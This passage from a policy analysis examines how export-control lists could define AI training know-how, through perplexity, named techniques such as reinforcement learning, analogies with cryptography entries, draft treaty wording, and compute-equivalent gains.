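Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks developers could cheat by raising perplexity with only trivial harm to the abilities they care about, but Davidmanheim thinks cheating would be harder than with most other measures, although easy for someone deliberately sabotaging results on a known text. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Because it assigns zero probability to any word containing that letter, its perplexity is infinite however capable it is. An official would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

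### Know-how that leaves before the test

Stein-Perlman also objects that developers would keep discovering better training methods while a limit on models was in force, and that a rival could steal them. An export control on know-how is meant to prevent that theft, but an entry based on performance can be applied only when there is a model to test.

Governments could at least test earlier. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump administration officials, estimates that in early 2026 the best models inside AI companies were about two months ahead of the public ones. The institute wants companies to disclose any system, at any stage of development, that matches or beats their best existing model on the government's classified tests. Companies would then learn sooner that a model was above a threshold, but still after much of the research had been done.

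Researchers first try their ideas on small models, which might score zero on a difficult test with or without a new method. Perplexity is more informative for these models, because a good pre-training method may lower it measurably. But a small model's perplexity would still be far from the controlled level, so someone would have to predict whether the improvement would hold in a larger model.

Information about research can be valuable to rivals even when it isn't tied to a tested model. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". An official could not use a list of test scores to directly classify a document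 containing such information.

The delay also creates a legal problem. Suppose an engineer messages a former colleague abroad in March to describe a new method, and in September the company finishes a model that passes the threshold only because of that method. An official could argue that the method was already "required" for "development" in March, even though no model above the threshold existed then. Under strict liability, the company might be liable for a message that it could not have classified correctly when the engineer sent it. A drafter could protect the company by applying the control only after a model reaches the threshold, but by then the colleague would already have the method.

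## Definitions that name techniques

An entry that names a training method would avoid this delay, because an engineer could check a new idea against the list before telling anyone, without waiting for a company to train and test a large model. The drafter could name the method with a single term, such as "reinforcement learning", or list several features that together identify it. Control lists have used both approaches for AI since at least the 1990s.

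### Expert systems and neural computers

An expert system is a program that applies rules taken from human specialists, such as "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, test for meningitis". The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Computers*, part of its control list of 3 December 1998, covered expert systems and software for their "inference engines", which apply the rules. To be covered, the software had to provide both "time dependent rules" and "primitives" (basic operations built into a program) "to handle the time characteristics of the rules and the facts".

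These conditions limited the entry to programs that can reason about when things happen. A program in a power station, for example, might stop a pump if the pressure has been falling for ten seconds and a valve opened less than a minute ago. The meningitis rule involves no timing, so the entry would not have covered a medical program made up of such rules.

The US version, in the Export Administration Regulations' *Definition of Terms* (2001), had the same two conditions. An expert system had to produce results by applying rules to data stored independently of the program. It also had to be able to do at least one of three things: automatically modify source code introduced by the user, provide knowledge about a class of problems in "quasi-natural language", or acquire the knowledge needed for its own development through "symbolic training".

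Wassenaar members revised their list in December 2000. To match the revised list, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of the Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Items* (2002) removed the US national security controls on expert-system software on 3 January 2002 and kept only the anti-terrorism controls. The rule gives no reason for the change. By August 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's general definitions no longer included expert systems.

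If the old entry were still in force, it would probably not cover today's most capable AI. A coding assistant based on a language model has two of the three listed abilities, modifying source code and answering in natural language, and one is enough. But its behaviour comes from billions of weights, and nobody can identify the rules it applies. Even if an official accepted the weights as rules, the model has no separate set of time-dependent rules or primitives for handling them. A bank's fraud software that flags a card used in two countries within an hour would fit the entry much better.

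Another US entry from 2001 could have the opposite effect. Entry 4D993 in the Export Administration Regulations' *Category 4* covered three kinds of software: tools for proving that programs are correct, tools for "the automatic generation of 'source codes'", and certain operating systems. The heading ends with the condition of being specially designed for "real time processing equipment". The entry is narrow if this condition applies to all three kinds, but if it applies only to the operating systems, the entry covers any AI model that can write a program. This ambiguity mattered much less when few programs could write other programs.

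The entry for neural computers is only a name in a short list that also includes "systolic array computers" and "optical computers". It refers to hardware that can change its own connections, which companies were then trying to build. An early Tech Monitor report described an AT&T chip that imitated the connections of a nervous system with a grid of switches. The entry depends on the type of hardware and has no speed threshold, so it could cover a laboratory chip with a few hundred artificial neurons but not a data centre with 50,000 ordinary AI chips. Neural networks did become the main form of AI, but as software rather than the kind of hardware the drafters had named.

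Broader terms would have lasted longer, but controls that relied on them would cover a large part of the software industry. Examples of such terms are "neural networks and deep learning", a category in a 2018 US consultation, and personalised recommendations based on data analysis, an item in China's technology catalogue.

### The 2020 entry for satellite images

The United States tried a much more detailed description in January 2020, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) created entry 0D521. The entry required a licence for every destination except Canada. It covered software specially designed to train a "Deep Convolutional Neural Network" to analyse geospatial imagery, such as satellite photographs, and "point clouds" (sets of data points with coordinates, such as those from a laser scan).

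A convolutional network slides a small set of weights, called a filter, across an image. At each position, the program multiplies the weights by the pixels under them and adds the results. For a single row of pixels x and a filter with three weights, the output at position i is

yᵢ = w₁xᵢ + w₂xᵢ₊₁ + w₃xᵢ₊₂

A filter with weights of −1, 0 and 1, applied to a row of pixels with brightness 5, 5, 5, 9, 9, gives outputs of 0, 4 and 4. The 4s mark an edge. A deep network has many layers of filters, so later layers can respond to larger patterns such as wheels and whole trucks. Training adjusts the filters' weights.

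The software also had to meet four conditions. Suppose a company's program learns to find trucks in satellite photographs and laser scans, and meets all four. The entry would no longer cover the program if the company changed any one of the features below.

The program had to provide a graphical user interface in which the user picks out objects, so that the software can extract "positive" samples that show a truck and "negative" ones that don't. The company could replace the interface with a typed command that reads the trucks' positions from a file, which the customer could create with someone else's labelling program. The company's program would then have no interface for picking out objects, and the labelling program would not train anything.

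It also had to reduce the variation between pixels by normalising the scale, colour and rotation of the positive samples. This means making the trucks similar in size and colouring and turning them to face the same way. Developers often instead make many copies of each sample, turn them to different angles and train the network on all of them, so that it learns to recognise a truck from any direction. A program that works this way does the same job but fails the condition, because it increases the variation in its samples.

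The next condition was that the software train a deep convolutional network on both kinds of sample. The entry did not define "deep", so an exporter with a network of three or four layers would have had to guess whether it qualified. The company could also try to avoid the condition by switching to a vision transformer, a design that became popular after the entry took effect. It cuts the image into patches and calculates how much each patch should influence the others. But programmers often write the step that first processes the patches as a convolution, so an official might ask whether that one layer makes the whole network convolutional.

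The company could also keep its network and change the arithmetic. A program can convert an image and a filter into frequencies with a Fourier transform, multiply them and convert the result back. With suitable padding at the edges, this gives the same output as sliding the filter across the image. An official would probably still call the network convolutional. The US definition of "image enhancement", which had the same wording in 2001 and 2026, lists both convolution and Fourier transforms as examples of the algorithms it covers, which avoids this dispute.

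Finally, the trained network had to identify objects by matching their "rotational pattern" with that of the positive samples. The entry did not define this phrase, and a network that has learned to recognise trucks at every angle may not match rotational patterns in any obvious sense. The company could also sell a program that only trains the network, and leave customers to run the trained network with other software.

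#### What a number would have added

The numerical limit that Aitel found missing from the entry would have helped with some borderline cases. If the drafter had defined "deep" as ten or more layers, for instance, two people could have counted the layers and agreed. But the company could still have avoided the entry by using a transformer or removing the interface. A minimum accuracy would have been harder to avoid, but it would have had the problems of performance tests.

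Aitel also argued that controlling one use of a technology achieves less the more uses the technology has, and that other developers were already close to building similar software. Lawyers saw similar issues when the rule appeared. Law360's *A Look at New Limits on Geospatial Imagery Software* suggested that machine-learning experts comment to the government on the definitions and on whether such software was available abroad.

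The entry may have been narrow on purpose. Its four conditions read like the feature list of a particular program. The table that contains it, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, allows officials to describe an item by model number, and the only other item there is a specific epoxy for hiding components from X-rays. If officials wanted to restrict one existing product for a short time, the wording may have been good enough, since the maker would have had to redesign the product to avoid the control. Such narrow wording is poorly suited to controlling methods that developers change every few weeks.

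The entry also covered only software, and the table's separate row for technology is empty. Under this entry, the company would have needed a licence to send its program to a foreign customer, but not to explain to the customer's engineers how to write a similar one.

#### The entry's later status

The Bureau of Industry and Security extended the temporary control twice, the second time until 6 January 2023. The United States had proposed an international version to the Wassenaar Arrangement in the control's first year. According to the Bureau's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), the members did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic and had too little time to discuss the proposal in 2021.

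A further extension would have needed a decision by a senior Commerce official and a notice in the Federal Register. In June 2026 the table still listed the entry with its 2023 end date and showed no amendment after January 2022. Under the table's terms, the software therefore became EAR99 on the 2023 end date unless officials had moved it to another entry. Someone who read only the description could easily think the control was still in force.

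### Why cryptography is easier to name

Control lists have had more success naming techniques in cryptography, which protects information by scrambling it with a secret key. A symmetric cipher uses the same key to scramble and unscramble a message. An asymmetric one uses two different but mathematically related keys, so that anyone can send a message that only the holder of the second key can read. The Wassenaar list of 2022 covers certain products that use these ciphers to keep data confidential:

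| Type of cipher | What the entry specifies | Examples in the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | A key longer than 56 bits | None |
| Asymmetric | Security that rests on factorising whole numbers longer than 512 bits | RSA |
| Asymmetric | Security that rests on discrete logarithms in a finite field larger than 512 bits | Diffie-Hellman |
| Asymmetric | Security that rests on discrete logarithms in other groups larger than 112 bits | Diffie-Hellman over an elliptic curve |
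| Asymmetric, post-quantum | Security that rests on finding the shortest or closest vector in a lattice | Kyber, NTRUEncrypt |
| Asymmetric, post-quantum | Security that rests on finding certain maps between elliptic curves | Supersingular Isogeny Key Encapsulation |
| Asymmetric, post-quantum | Security that rests on decoding random codes | McEliece |

The numbers represent how much work an attacker would have to do. A 56-bit key has 2⁵⁶ possible values, about 72 quadrillion, which an attacker can try one by one. The best general attack on an elliptic-curve group takes roughly as many steps as the square root of the group's size. The square root of 2¹¹² is 2⁵⁶, so the two thresholds represent about the same amount of work, even though the ciphers work differently.

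Defining ciphers by the mathematical problems they rely on makes renaming much less useful as a way to avoid controls. RSA relies on a large number that is the product of two primes, and anyone who can find the primes can read the messages. Suppose a company makes small changes to RSA and sells it under a new name. An official can ask whether a fast way to factorise large numbers would break the new cipher. If it would, the cipher's security rests on factorisation, and the company only needs to check the key length to know whether the entry covers it.

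A cipher's designer also has good reason to answer honestly. Customers want to know why they should trust the cipher, and designers usually tell them that breaking it would require solving a problem mathematicians have failed to solve for decades. Both ends of a connection must also use the same cipher, so a seller who quietly changes it loses compatibility with everyone else's products. AI developers face neither pressure, because their customers can use the finished model without knowing how the company trained it.

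Training methods are supported only by experimental results, so officials have no test for them equivalent to asking whether a cipher would fail if factorisation became easy. To find out whether two differently named methods are the same, an official has to compare their details or run both.

Some other listed techniques involve measurable physical properties. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines "quantum cryptography" as a family of techniques for setting up a shared key by measuring the quantum properties of a physical system. "Radar frequency agility" is any technique that changes a radar's frequency between pulses, or groups of pulses, in a pseudo-random sequence and by at least the bandwidth of a pulse. Anyone with a suitable receiver can measure that change, so the radar can still meet the definition after its manufacturer completely rewrites the software. Nobody can similarly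 detect a particular mixture of training data from a model's answers.

#### Limits of the cryptography entries

If a definition names a mathematical problem, a designer can still choose a different one. Large quantum computers could factorise numbers and find discrete logarithms quickly, so cryptographers developed ciphers based on other problems. These fell outside the asymmetric part of the entry until Wassenaar members agreed in 2018 to add the post-quantum families. The United States adopted the change the following year. The gap was smaller than it looks, because most products that use such a cipher to exchange keys then encrypt the data with a symmetric key of at least 128 bits, which the symmetric part of the entry covers. A new asymmetric cipher based on an unlisted problem could still fall outside the asymmetric part.

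The post-quantum clauses are also less precise, because they give no key lengths. In 2022, two researchers broke one of their examples, Supersingular Isogeny Key Encapsulation, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. The entry can therefore cover a cipher that offers no protection, which does little harm but shows that naming a technique does not indicate its current value.

A clearly worded entry can still be poorly targeted. The encryption entry is, in Diver's terms, more transparent than congruent, because phones, web browsers and payment systems all use ciphers above its thresholds. The lists therefore need separate exemptions for mass-market products.

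The biggest difference between encryption controls and controls on AI training is what governments want to control. According to its 2001 definitions, the United States controlled encryption software for its capacity to encrypt information, "not because of any informational or theoretical value" that it might have. An exporter can check whether a product encrypts data, but training know-how is controlled entirely for its informational value.

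### One method written three ways

Reinforcement learning is a likely candidate for a named entry, because it has produced many of the recent gains in language models. Suppose a government tries to avoid covering robots and board games by writing:

*"Technology" for training a language model by reinforcement learning, in which a program grades the model's answers.*

A company gives its model a math problem and has it write eight answers. A program marks two right and six wrong. The company wants to make the model more likely to write answers like the two right ones, and can describe how to do this in at least three ways.

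The standard description uses rewards. Each answer i gets a reward rᵢ, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let gᵢ be the direction in which the weights would have to move to make that answer more likely, and let η be the step size. With n answers, the program changes the weights w to

w + (η/n)(r₁g₁ + r₂g₂ + … + rₙgₙ)

This is reinforcement learning in its simplest form, and the entry clearly covers it.

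Another engineer might describe the work as filtering data. The company throws away the six wrong answers and trains the model to imitate the two right ones, as if they came from a textbook. If k answers remain and the step size is μ, the new weights are

w + (μ/k)(the sum of g for the k right answers)

The wrong answers had a reward of zero, so they added nothing to the first formula either. The two formulas give identical weights if μ = ηk/n. With eight answers and two right, a step size of 0.0008 in the first version corresponds to 0.0002 in the second, and both multiply each right answer's g by 0.0001. Engineers commonly call the second version "fine-tuning on filtered data", a phrase that doesn't contain the listed name.

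In the third version, the company keeps all eight answers, puts the word "right" or "wrong" in front of each, and trains the model to predict the labelled text in the ordinary way. Later it puts "right" at the start of a new answer and lets the model continue. The arithmetic is different because the model also learns from the wrong answers, but the aim is the same. An engineer could reasonably call this data labelling.

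The first two versions match exactly only in this simple case. Developers often subtract the average reward so that training also pushes the model away from wrong answers, which simple filtering can't do. A company that used filtering to avoid the entry might therefore have to accept a weaker method, in which case naming the technique in the entry would have some effect.

Avoiding a definition that names a technique takes little work when a company exports an explanation instead of a program. The seller of the satellite software would have had to remove an interface or replace a network. An engineer who wants to pass on a training method can keep using reinforcement learning at work and describe the method in terms of filtered data. A competent recipient can convert the description back with a few lines of algebra. Entries that name techniques are therefore weakest for the know-how they would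 be meant to protect.

Naming a secret method precisely in a public list reveals to every rival that the method exists and is valuable enough to control. Even a short description could show another developer which of many possible experiments to run next. A vague description would reveal less, but exporters would have more trouble working out what the rule covers. If the government classified the description, most of the engineers who have to follow the rule could not read it.

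### Adding "or equivalent"

A drafter could try to stop this kind of rewording by covering reinforcement learning "or equivalent" methods. Control lists already use similar phrases. The 2002 US rule covered ball bearings in a stated international tolerance class, two named American classes "or other national equivalents", and any better class. The phrase works there because a tolerance class limits how far a bearing may deviate from its ideal dimensions, so an engineer can measure a bearing made to a Japanese standard and check it against the same limits.

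An earlier version of the cryptography entry covered products with more than 56 bits of symmetric key length "or equivalent". A technical note defined the equivalents as factorisation above 512 bits and the two kinds of discrete logarithm, so exporters did not have to decide for themselves what counted.

In the draft AI entry, "equivalent" could mean at least three things. If it means the arithmetic is the same, the entry covers filtering in the simple case but not labelling. An exporter could then avoid the entry by changing the formula slightly, such as by giving a little more weight to shorter answers. The official would have to decide how much the formula can change and still count as the same arithmetic.

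If "equivalent" means having the same purpose, the entry covers all three versions and much more. It would cover a company that pays mathematicians to write correct solutions and trains a model on them, and a teacher who fine-tunes a small published model on marked homework, because both are trying to make right answers more likely. The drafter could limit the term to methods in which a program does the grading, but a company could then avoid the control by having people grade the answers, or by having a program grade them and people approve the marks.

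Under a similar doctrine in US patent law, a product can infringe a patent without matching its exact words. One common test is whether the product does substantially the same thing, in substantially the same way, to get the same result. Courts apply this test after the fact, with a detailed published patent and experts on both sides. An engineer deciding whether to send a message has neither, so a phrase that works in a patent dispute could leave exporters unsure what is controlled.

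The remaining possibility is that "equivalent" means producing the same result. Some existing definitions are based only on the result. The 2001 US definition of a "frequency synthesizer" covers any source that produces several output frequencies from a smaller number of standard ones, "regardless of the actual technique used". An engineer can measure the device's outputs. The result of a training method is a better model, so an entry that defined the method by its result would have to specify how much better the model must be, and compared with what.

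## Definitions based on a technique's effect on capability

A control list could define training methods by their effect and cover anything that makes a model more capable or cheaper to train. An exporter would gain little by describing a method differently, because its effect would be the same.

The most direct attempts at such a definition are in two proposed treaties that would halt the development of the most powerful AI. They err on the side of restricting too much research, whereas an export control leaves a company free to do the research and limits whom it can tell. Someone drafting an export control on know-how based on its effect could still borrow the treaties' wording.

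### Two draft treaties

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) defines an "algorithmic improvement" as an advance in AI algorithms, methodologies, architectures or techniques that improves AI capabilities, reduces the computing resources, data, time or cost needed to develop advanced AI systems, or does both.

The definition has no minimum, so a technique that saves one percent of the cost of a training run qualifies. It also has no criteria for which AI systems are "advanced" and no baseline for judging whether a new method is an improvement. It is unclear whether the definition covers failed experiments, because a list of them can be valuable to a rival, but it would be odd to call a failure an advance.

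These gaps cause no problems in Miotti's treaty because its obligations are based on training compute and never use the term. Governments would ban AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, regulate those trained with more than 10²¹, and meet at least once a year to review the ban's threshold.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) base a proposed prohibition on a similar idea in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans until it is safe. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. The coalition would also restrict research, because better methods would otherwise make the permitted runs steadily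 more powerful. A single advance can also bring a large gain. The paper cites an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2.

Article VIII of the draft restricts four kinds of research:

- improvements to training methods for general-purpose AI that would "significantly" increase capabilities towards superintelligence, or "dramatically" reduce the computing resources needed to develop it;
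- methods of spreading training across many sites that would allow development outside monitored facilities, and methods designed to evade the compute limits;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Only the first two concern training know-how. The first uses "significantly" and "dramatically" where a chip entry would give a number, and two engineers could disagree about whether a 20 percent saving is dramatic. Scher and colleagues add to the difficulty by writing in their commentary that the prohibition would need to cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train or more capable. Another version of the text, *Article VIII* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, omits both adverbs and restricts any improvement in frontier training methods that would raise capabilities or make AI more efficient to develop,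 deploy or use.

The two treaties also differ on prompting, the wording of instructions to a finished model. Miotti gives new prompting techniques as an example of the progress that will make thresholds outdated. Scher and colleagues exclude prompting from their definition of the methods used to create frontier models because it does not change a model's parameters.

The MIRI draft permits research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, if it does not advance general abilities. That condition is difficult to apply to methods. Suppose researchers at a hospital find a better way to adjust a model's weights while training it to read X-rays. The method might work just as well on a language model, and the researchers may never have tried it on one.

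### The committee that decides

The draft leaves the boundary to a Research Controls division with a representative from each member country. The division would sort restricted research into "controlled" work, which governments monitor, and "prohibited" work, which they must prevent. It would answer researchers' questions about where the boundary lies, and could propose moving it. In an emergency, the head of the coalition's technical body could move the boundary at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, and either could veto a change.

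Critics object that this amounts to appointing a committee to decide what counts as dangerous AI research and then banning whatever it picks. A committee under pressure to allow more research could draw a poor boundary and pretend it was good. The drafters concede that they don't yet have good answers about the article's details. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) later returns to the subject.

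Their commentary also cites the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent. The act made all data on the manufacture of atomic weapons secret by default, including data that a private company creates, and officials have made everyday decisions about the exact boundary ever since. This shows that a government can run such a committee, but the act's definition is easier to apply because it is based on subject matter. A physicist can usually tell from reading a document whether it concerns making a bomb, but an engineer can't tell from a description of a training method whether it will "significantly" improve a model.

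Some critics have suggested more precise tests, such as restricting any method that still works well when another researcher uses it in a different field. That test would exempt much specialised work, but it would also restrict the technique of keeping a model's weights small, which developers use in almost every field.

Leaving the decision to a committee also makes an export control harder to comply with. Companies can already ask the Bureau of Industry and Security to classify an item, but an engineer has to suspect that a method is controlled before asking, and then wait for an answer. In Diver's terms, the MIRI definition may be congruent, because the committee can always adjust it to fit its purpose, but it is not transparent to the people who have to obey it.

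### Putting a number on the improvement

A drafter could try to replace "significantly" with a measurement. The best candidate is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to rise to match the improvement that a technique gives. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, set out four steps for calculating it:

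1. Train a model without the technique, using compute C, and measure its performance.
2. Train a model with the technique, using the same compute, and measure its performance.
3. Estimate C′, the compute a model without the technique would need to match the better result.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Suppose a model trained with 10²⁴ operations scores 60 on a test, and scores 66 with a new technique. If a model without the technique needs 3 × 10²⁴ operations to score 66, the compute-equivalent gain is 3. An entry could then read:

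*"Technology" for training an artificial intelligence model that gives a compute-equivalent gain of 2 or more on Test T.*

Davidson and colleagues used other researchers' results instead of running new experiments. They looked for cases where a smaller model with a technique beat a larger model without it, and took the ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller's as a lower bound on the technique's gain. Developers apply most of these techniques after the main training run. The techniques are now old and public, but the results show how the measure works in practice.

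| Technique | What the developer does | A large gain | A small gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Trains the model to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine | More than 20 on facts, maths and dates | None on translation |
| Few-shot prompting | Puts a few solved examples in front of the question | More than 26 on a set of language tasks | About 2 on two other tests |
| Data cleaning | Keeps the mathematical notation when preparing scientific papers for training | More than 67 on hard maths | About 5 on easier maths and science |
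| InstructGPT | Trains the model on people's examples and ratings of answers | More than 3,900 on following instructions | None on many language tests |

The choice of test therefore matters more than the threshold. With a threshold of 2, the draft entry would cover Toolformer if Test T measured arithmetic but not if it measured translation. An average over many tests would be steadier, but the later paper *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements* lists its reliance on an ill-defined "average task" among its serious limitations.

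A technique can also have a large gain because extra compute barely helps. If a hundred times as much compute raises a test score by only one point, any technique that adds one point has a gain of 100. In an extreme case, Davidson and colleagues fitted a trend line to results on a hard maths test and estimated a gain of 1.2 million for cleaned data combined with a vote among many answers. They thought some of their estimates were implausibly high.

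If a model can't do a task at all without a technique, extra compute might never match the technique's effect. The gain would then have no value to compare with a threshold, even though officials would presumably want to control such a technique more than most.

### Ten small improvements

Progress often comes in small steps, which a threshold for individual techniques can miss entirely. Suppose a company finds ten techniques, each with a gain of 1.12. If the gains multiply, the whole set is worth

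1.12¹⁰ ≈ 3.1

A threshold of 2 covers none of the ten techniques. An engineer could send them abroad in ten separate messages without a licence, and together they would give the recipient the equivalent of three times as much computing power.

Lowering the threshold to 1.1 would cover all ten techniques, but also many routine adjustments. The drafter could instead apply the threshold to the combined effect of all the techniques a recipient has received. Six of the techniques have a combined effect of 1.97 and seven have a combined effect of 2.21, so the seventh message would need a licence although it is no more valuable than the first. The company would have to keep a record of everything its staff had told each recipient. A recipient could also get six techniques from one company and six from another without either company needing a licence.

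The gains from separate techniques may not multiply. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, took a small modern transformer, changed one component at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same performance. They also built a "retro" transformer with four components of roughly 2017 design. Multiplying the separate gains of the four newer components predicts that the modern version is 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one. The measured figure was 1.33 using lines fitted to models of many sizes, and 2.7 using individual training runs. A control threshold of 2 would therefore cover the same package of know-how under one reasonable calculation but not the other.

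Gundlach and colleagues suggest that old parts work badly in a new system. A Model T engine would probably perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping engines would exaggerate how much engines have improved. Similarly, the gain an exporter measures for a technique depends on the rest of the recipe. Suppose a company's old recipe needs 100 units of compute to reach a certain result, 90 with technique A, 90 with technique B and 60 with both. Adding A to the old recipe gives a gain of 100/90, or 1.11. Removing A from the finished recipe raises the compute from 60 to 90, a gain of 1.5 for A. A company that wanted to stay below a threshold of 1.3 would report the first calculation.

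A company could also make the gain from a new method appear smaller by tuning the old one better. Developers long considered one simple optimiser much worse than its modern replacement for training transformers, and Gundlach and colleagues measured a gap of 1.67. Other researchers have found that the gap nearly disappears when the older optimiser is given the right settings.

Some valuable know-how has no compute-equivalent gain, because the measure counts only arithmetic operations. FlashAttention, a widely used technique, saves time and energy without changing the number of operations. Methods for splitting a model across thousands of chips make large runs possible, but they don't make each operation more productive. Miotti's wording, which mentions time and cost, would cover both.

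### Gains that grow with the training run

The main finding of Gundlach and colleagues is that a technique's gain can depend on how much compute the developer uses. They trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time, in a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters. For each type they fitted a line of the form

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−a)

where L is the average loss, C is the training compute and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can avoid. A larger value of a means that the model improves faster as compute grows. They found a = 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern transformers. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. Dividing by C gives a gain proportional to C^0.39, so every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage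 by about 2.4.

The gain from the transformer was 7.9 at one level of performance and 29 at a higher one. Extrapolating gives about 77 at the compute levels of 2017, when researchers introduced it. Because the gain varies, a control list could not state it as a single number.

Advice on how to spend a computing budget shows the same effect. With a given budget, a developer can train a larger model on less data or a smaller one on more. In 2020 an influential study recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model, and in 2022 another showed that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. According to a formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive, switching to the newer advice gives a gain of about 1.2 for a run of 10²⁰ operations, 3.7 for 1.3 × 10²² and 18 for 10²⁴. These figures assume that developers had been following the older advice, which is uncertain. The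 newer advice fits in one sentence, and whether it passed a threshold of 2 would depend on the size of the run the official had in mind.

At 2023 compute levels, they estimate that all the changes they reviewed were together worth a factor of about 3,360. The transformer and the newer advice on budgets account for 88 percent of this on a logarithmic scale. These figures are rough because the final experiments took three days on eight older chips, and the results for large runs are extrapolated across several powers of ten. Changing the difference between the two values of a by 25 percent could put the total anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Gains that grow with scale account for most of the total in either case, so that finding is more reliable than the exact figures.

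Later work mostly supports the pattern. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from August 2026, discusses mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Gundlach and colleagues had assumed a constant gain of 2 for this design. Forethought cites one estimate of 7 at 10²² operations and another of 20 at 10²⁰, with the gain still rising with compute in both cases. It expects reinforcement learning to behave similarly but finds no conclusive evidence. It also mentions research suggesting that filtering the training data helps small runs and can harm very large ones. A company that tested such a filter on a small model could therefore have to apply for a licence to export it, even though a leading developer would have no use for it.

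The pattern may have a less fundamental cause. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because their employers kept building larger computers. Researchers with a fixed supply of chips might look for methods that suit small runs instead. Export controls on chips create roughly those conditions in the countries they target.

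A drafter could deal with scale by specifying it in the entry, for example "a gain of 2 or more at 10²⁶ operations". The entry would also need a baseline. Gundlach and colleagues show that a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models appears to improve rapidly when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers, because they assume a constant gain of 2 over transformers. The best published method is probably the most sensible baseline, since published information is outside export control. The rule that created entry 4E091 used a similar comparison for its adjustment to the compute threshold.

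Even then, the number would describe the technique's effect when the sender uses it. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that some innovations may be specific to one company's combination of models and hardware. A recipient without suitable chips could still store such a method until it had them.

Forethought concludes that if most gains grow with compute, a limit on compute achieves more by itself and there is less need to restrict research. The conclusion is about research bans, but it applies to export controls too. If compute keeps growing, large gains become so obvious that other developers will find them anyway. For example, even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale. Secrecy is therefore less likely to hold back a well-equipped rival for long, but even a year's delay could still be useful to a government.

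### When nobody knows the gain yet

Measuring a gain directly is most expensive for the best techniques. To show that a method has a gain of 3 in a run of 10²⁶ operations, a company would have to train a comparison model with the old method, using 3 × 10²⁶ operations. No company would do this to classify a message. Companies would instead run small experiments and extrapolate from the results.

Suppose a researcher measures a gain of 1.3 at 10²⁰ operations and 1.6 at 10²¹. If the gain keeps growing at the same rate, it will reach about 4.5 at 10²⁶. But if each measurement could be wrong by five percent, the projected gain could be anywhere from 2.6 to 7.8. If the threshold were 5, neither the researcher nor an official could say whether the method was controlled.

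Some methods give no early sign of their value. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) describes advances that help only slightly in small experiments, or make results worse, but give large benefits with more compute. A researcher might describe such a method to a friend abroad as a failed idea. If it worked in a large run two years later, the message would turn out to have contained the information the entry was meant to control.

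The drafter could base the test on what the sender reasonably believed at the time. This would be fairer to the researcher, but it would replace the measurement with a judgement about the sender's state of mind. It would also reward companies that avoided testing their ideas before discussing them.

### Listing what is allowed

The MIRI draft also provides for the reverse, a list of permitted techniques. Training runs below 10²² operations, which would take 16 leading AI chips of 2025 about a week, need no approval. Runs above 10²⁴ are banned, with exemptions for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Between these limits, developers may use only methods on an "AI Technique Whitelist" that the coalition's technical body maintains. They must submit their training code and data for review, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site check the code against the list before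 training starts.

A list of permitted methods avoids several of the problems with measuring gains. Nobody has to estimate how much a new method helps, because it is off limits until officials add it to the list. The public list reveals nothing about secret methods. If the same approach applied to information, it would also cover failed experiments and ideas that look useless in small tests.

But companies can again benefit from rewording their descriptions of techniques, because officials have to name the techniques they allow. If the list of allowed techniques includes fine-tuning on filtered data, a company can describe simple reinforcement learning that way. Inspectors who have the code can check what it does, but an export official never sees most of the messages that engineers send.

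A list of techniques also covers little of how developers combine them. The 2022 advice on model size and data recommends a different ratio between two quantities that every developer already chooses, and involves no new technique. If the list left such ratios open, a company could share the best ones freely, but if it fixed them, every change to a data mixture or step size would need approval. The MIRI draft lets officials approve a set of small modifications before each run, which is manageable for a few inspected runs but not for thousands of daily conversations.

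A permitted list would raise a further difficulty in export law, because it is useful to exporters only if it exempts methods that would otherwise need a licence. Published methods don't need one, so the useful entries would be unpublished methods that officials consider harmless. A company could not have such a method listed without revealing it to competitors, and once the method was public it would no longer need the listing. The list would therefore contain little except what everyone may already share. In effect, all unpublished training know-how would need a licence, and how well the rule worked would depend on the exceptions for particular senders and recipients.

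## How definitions go out of date and how they are updated

The wording of a control list entry stays fixed between updates, while AI developers keep training larger models and finding better methods. An entry with a compute threshold can go out of date because ordinary models exceed the threshold, because developers can build equally capable models without reaching it, or because the know-how the entry covers is no longer secret. These problems need different corrections, some of which conflict.

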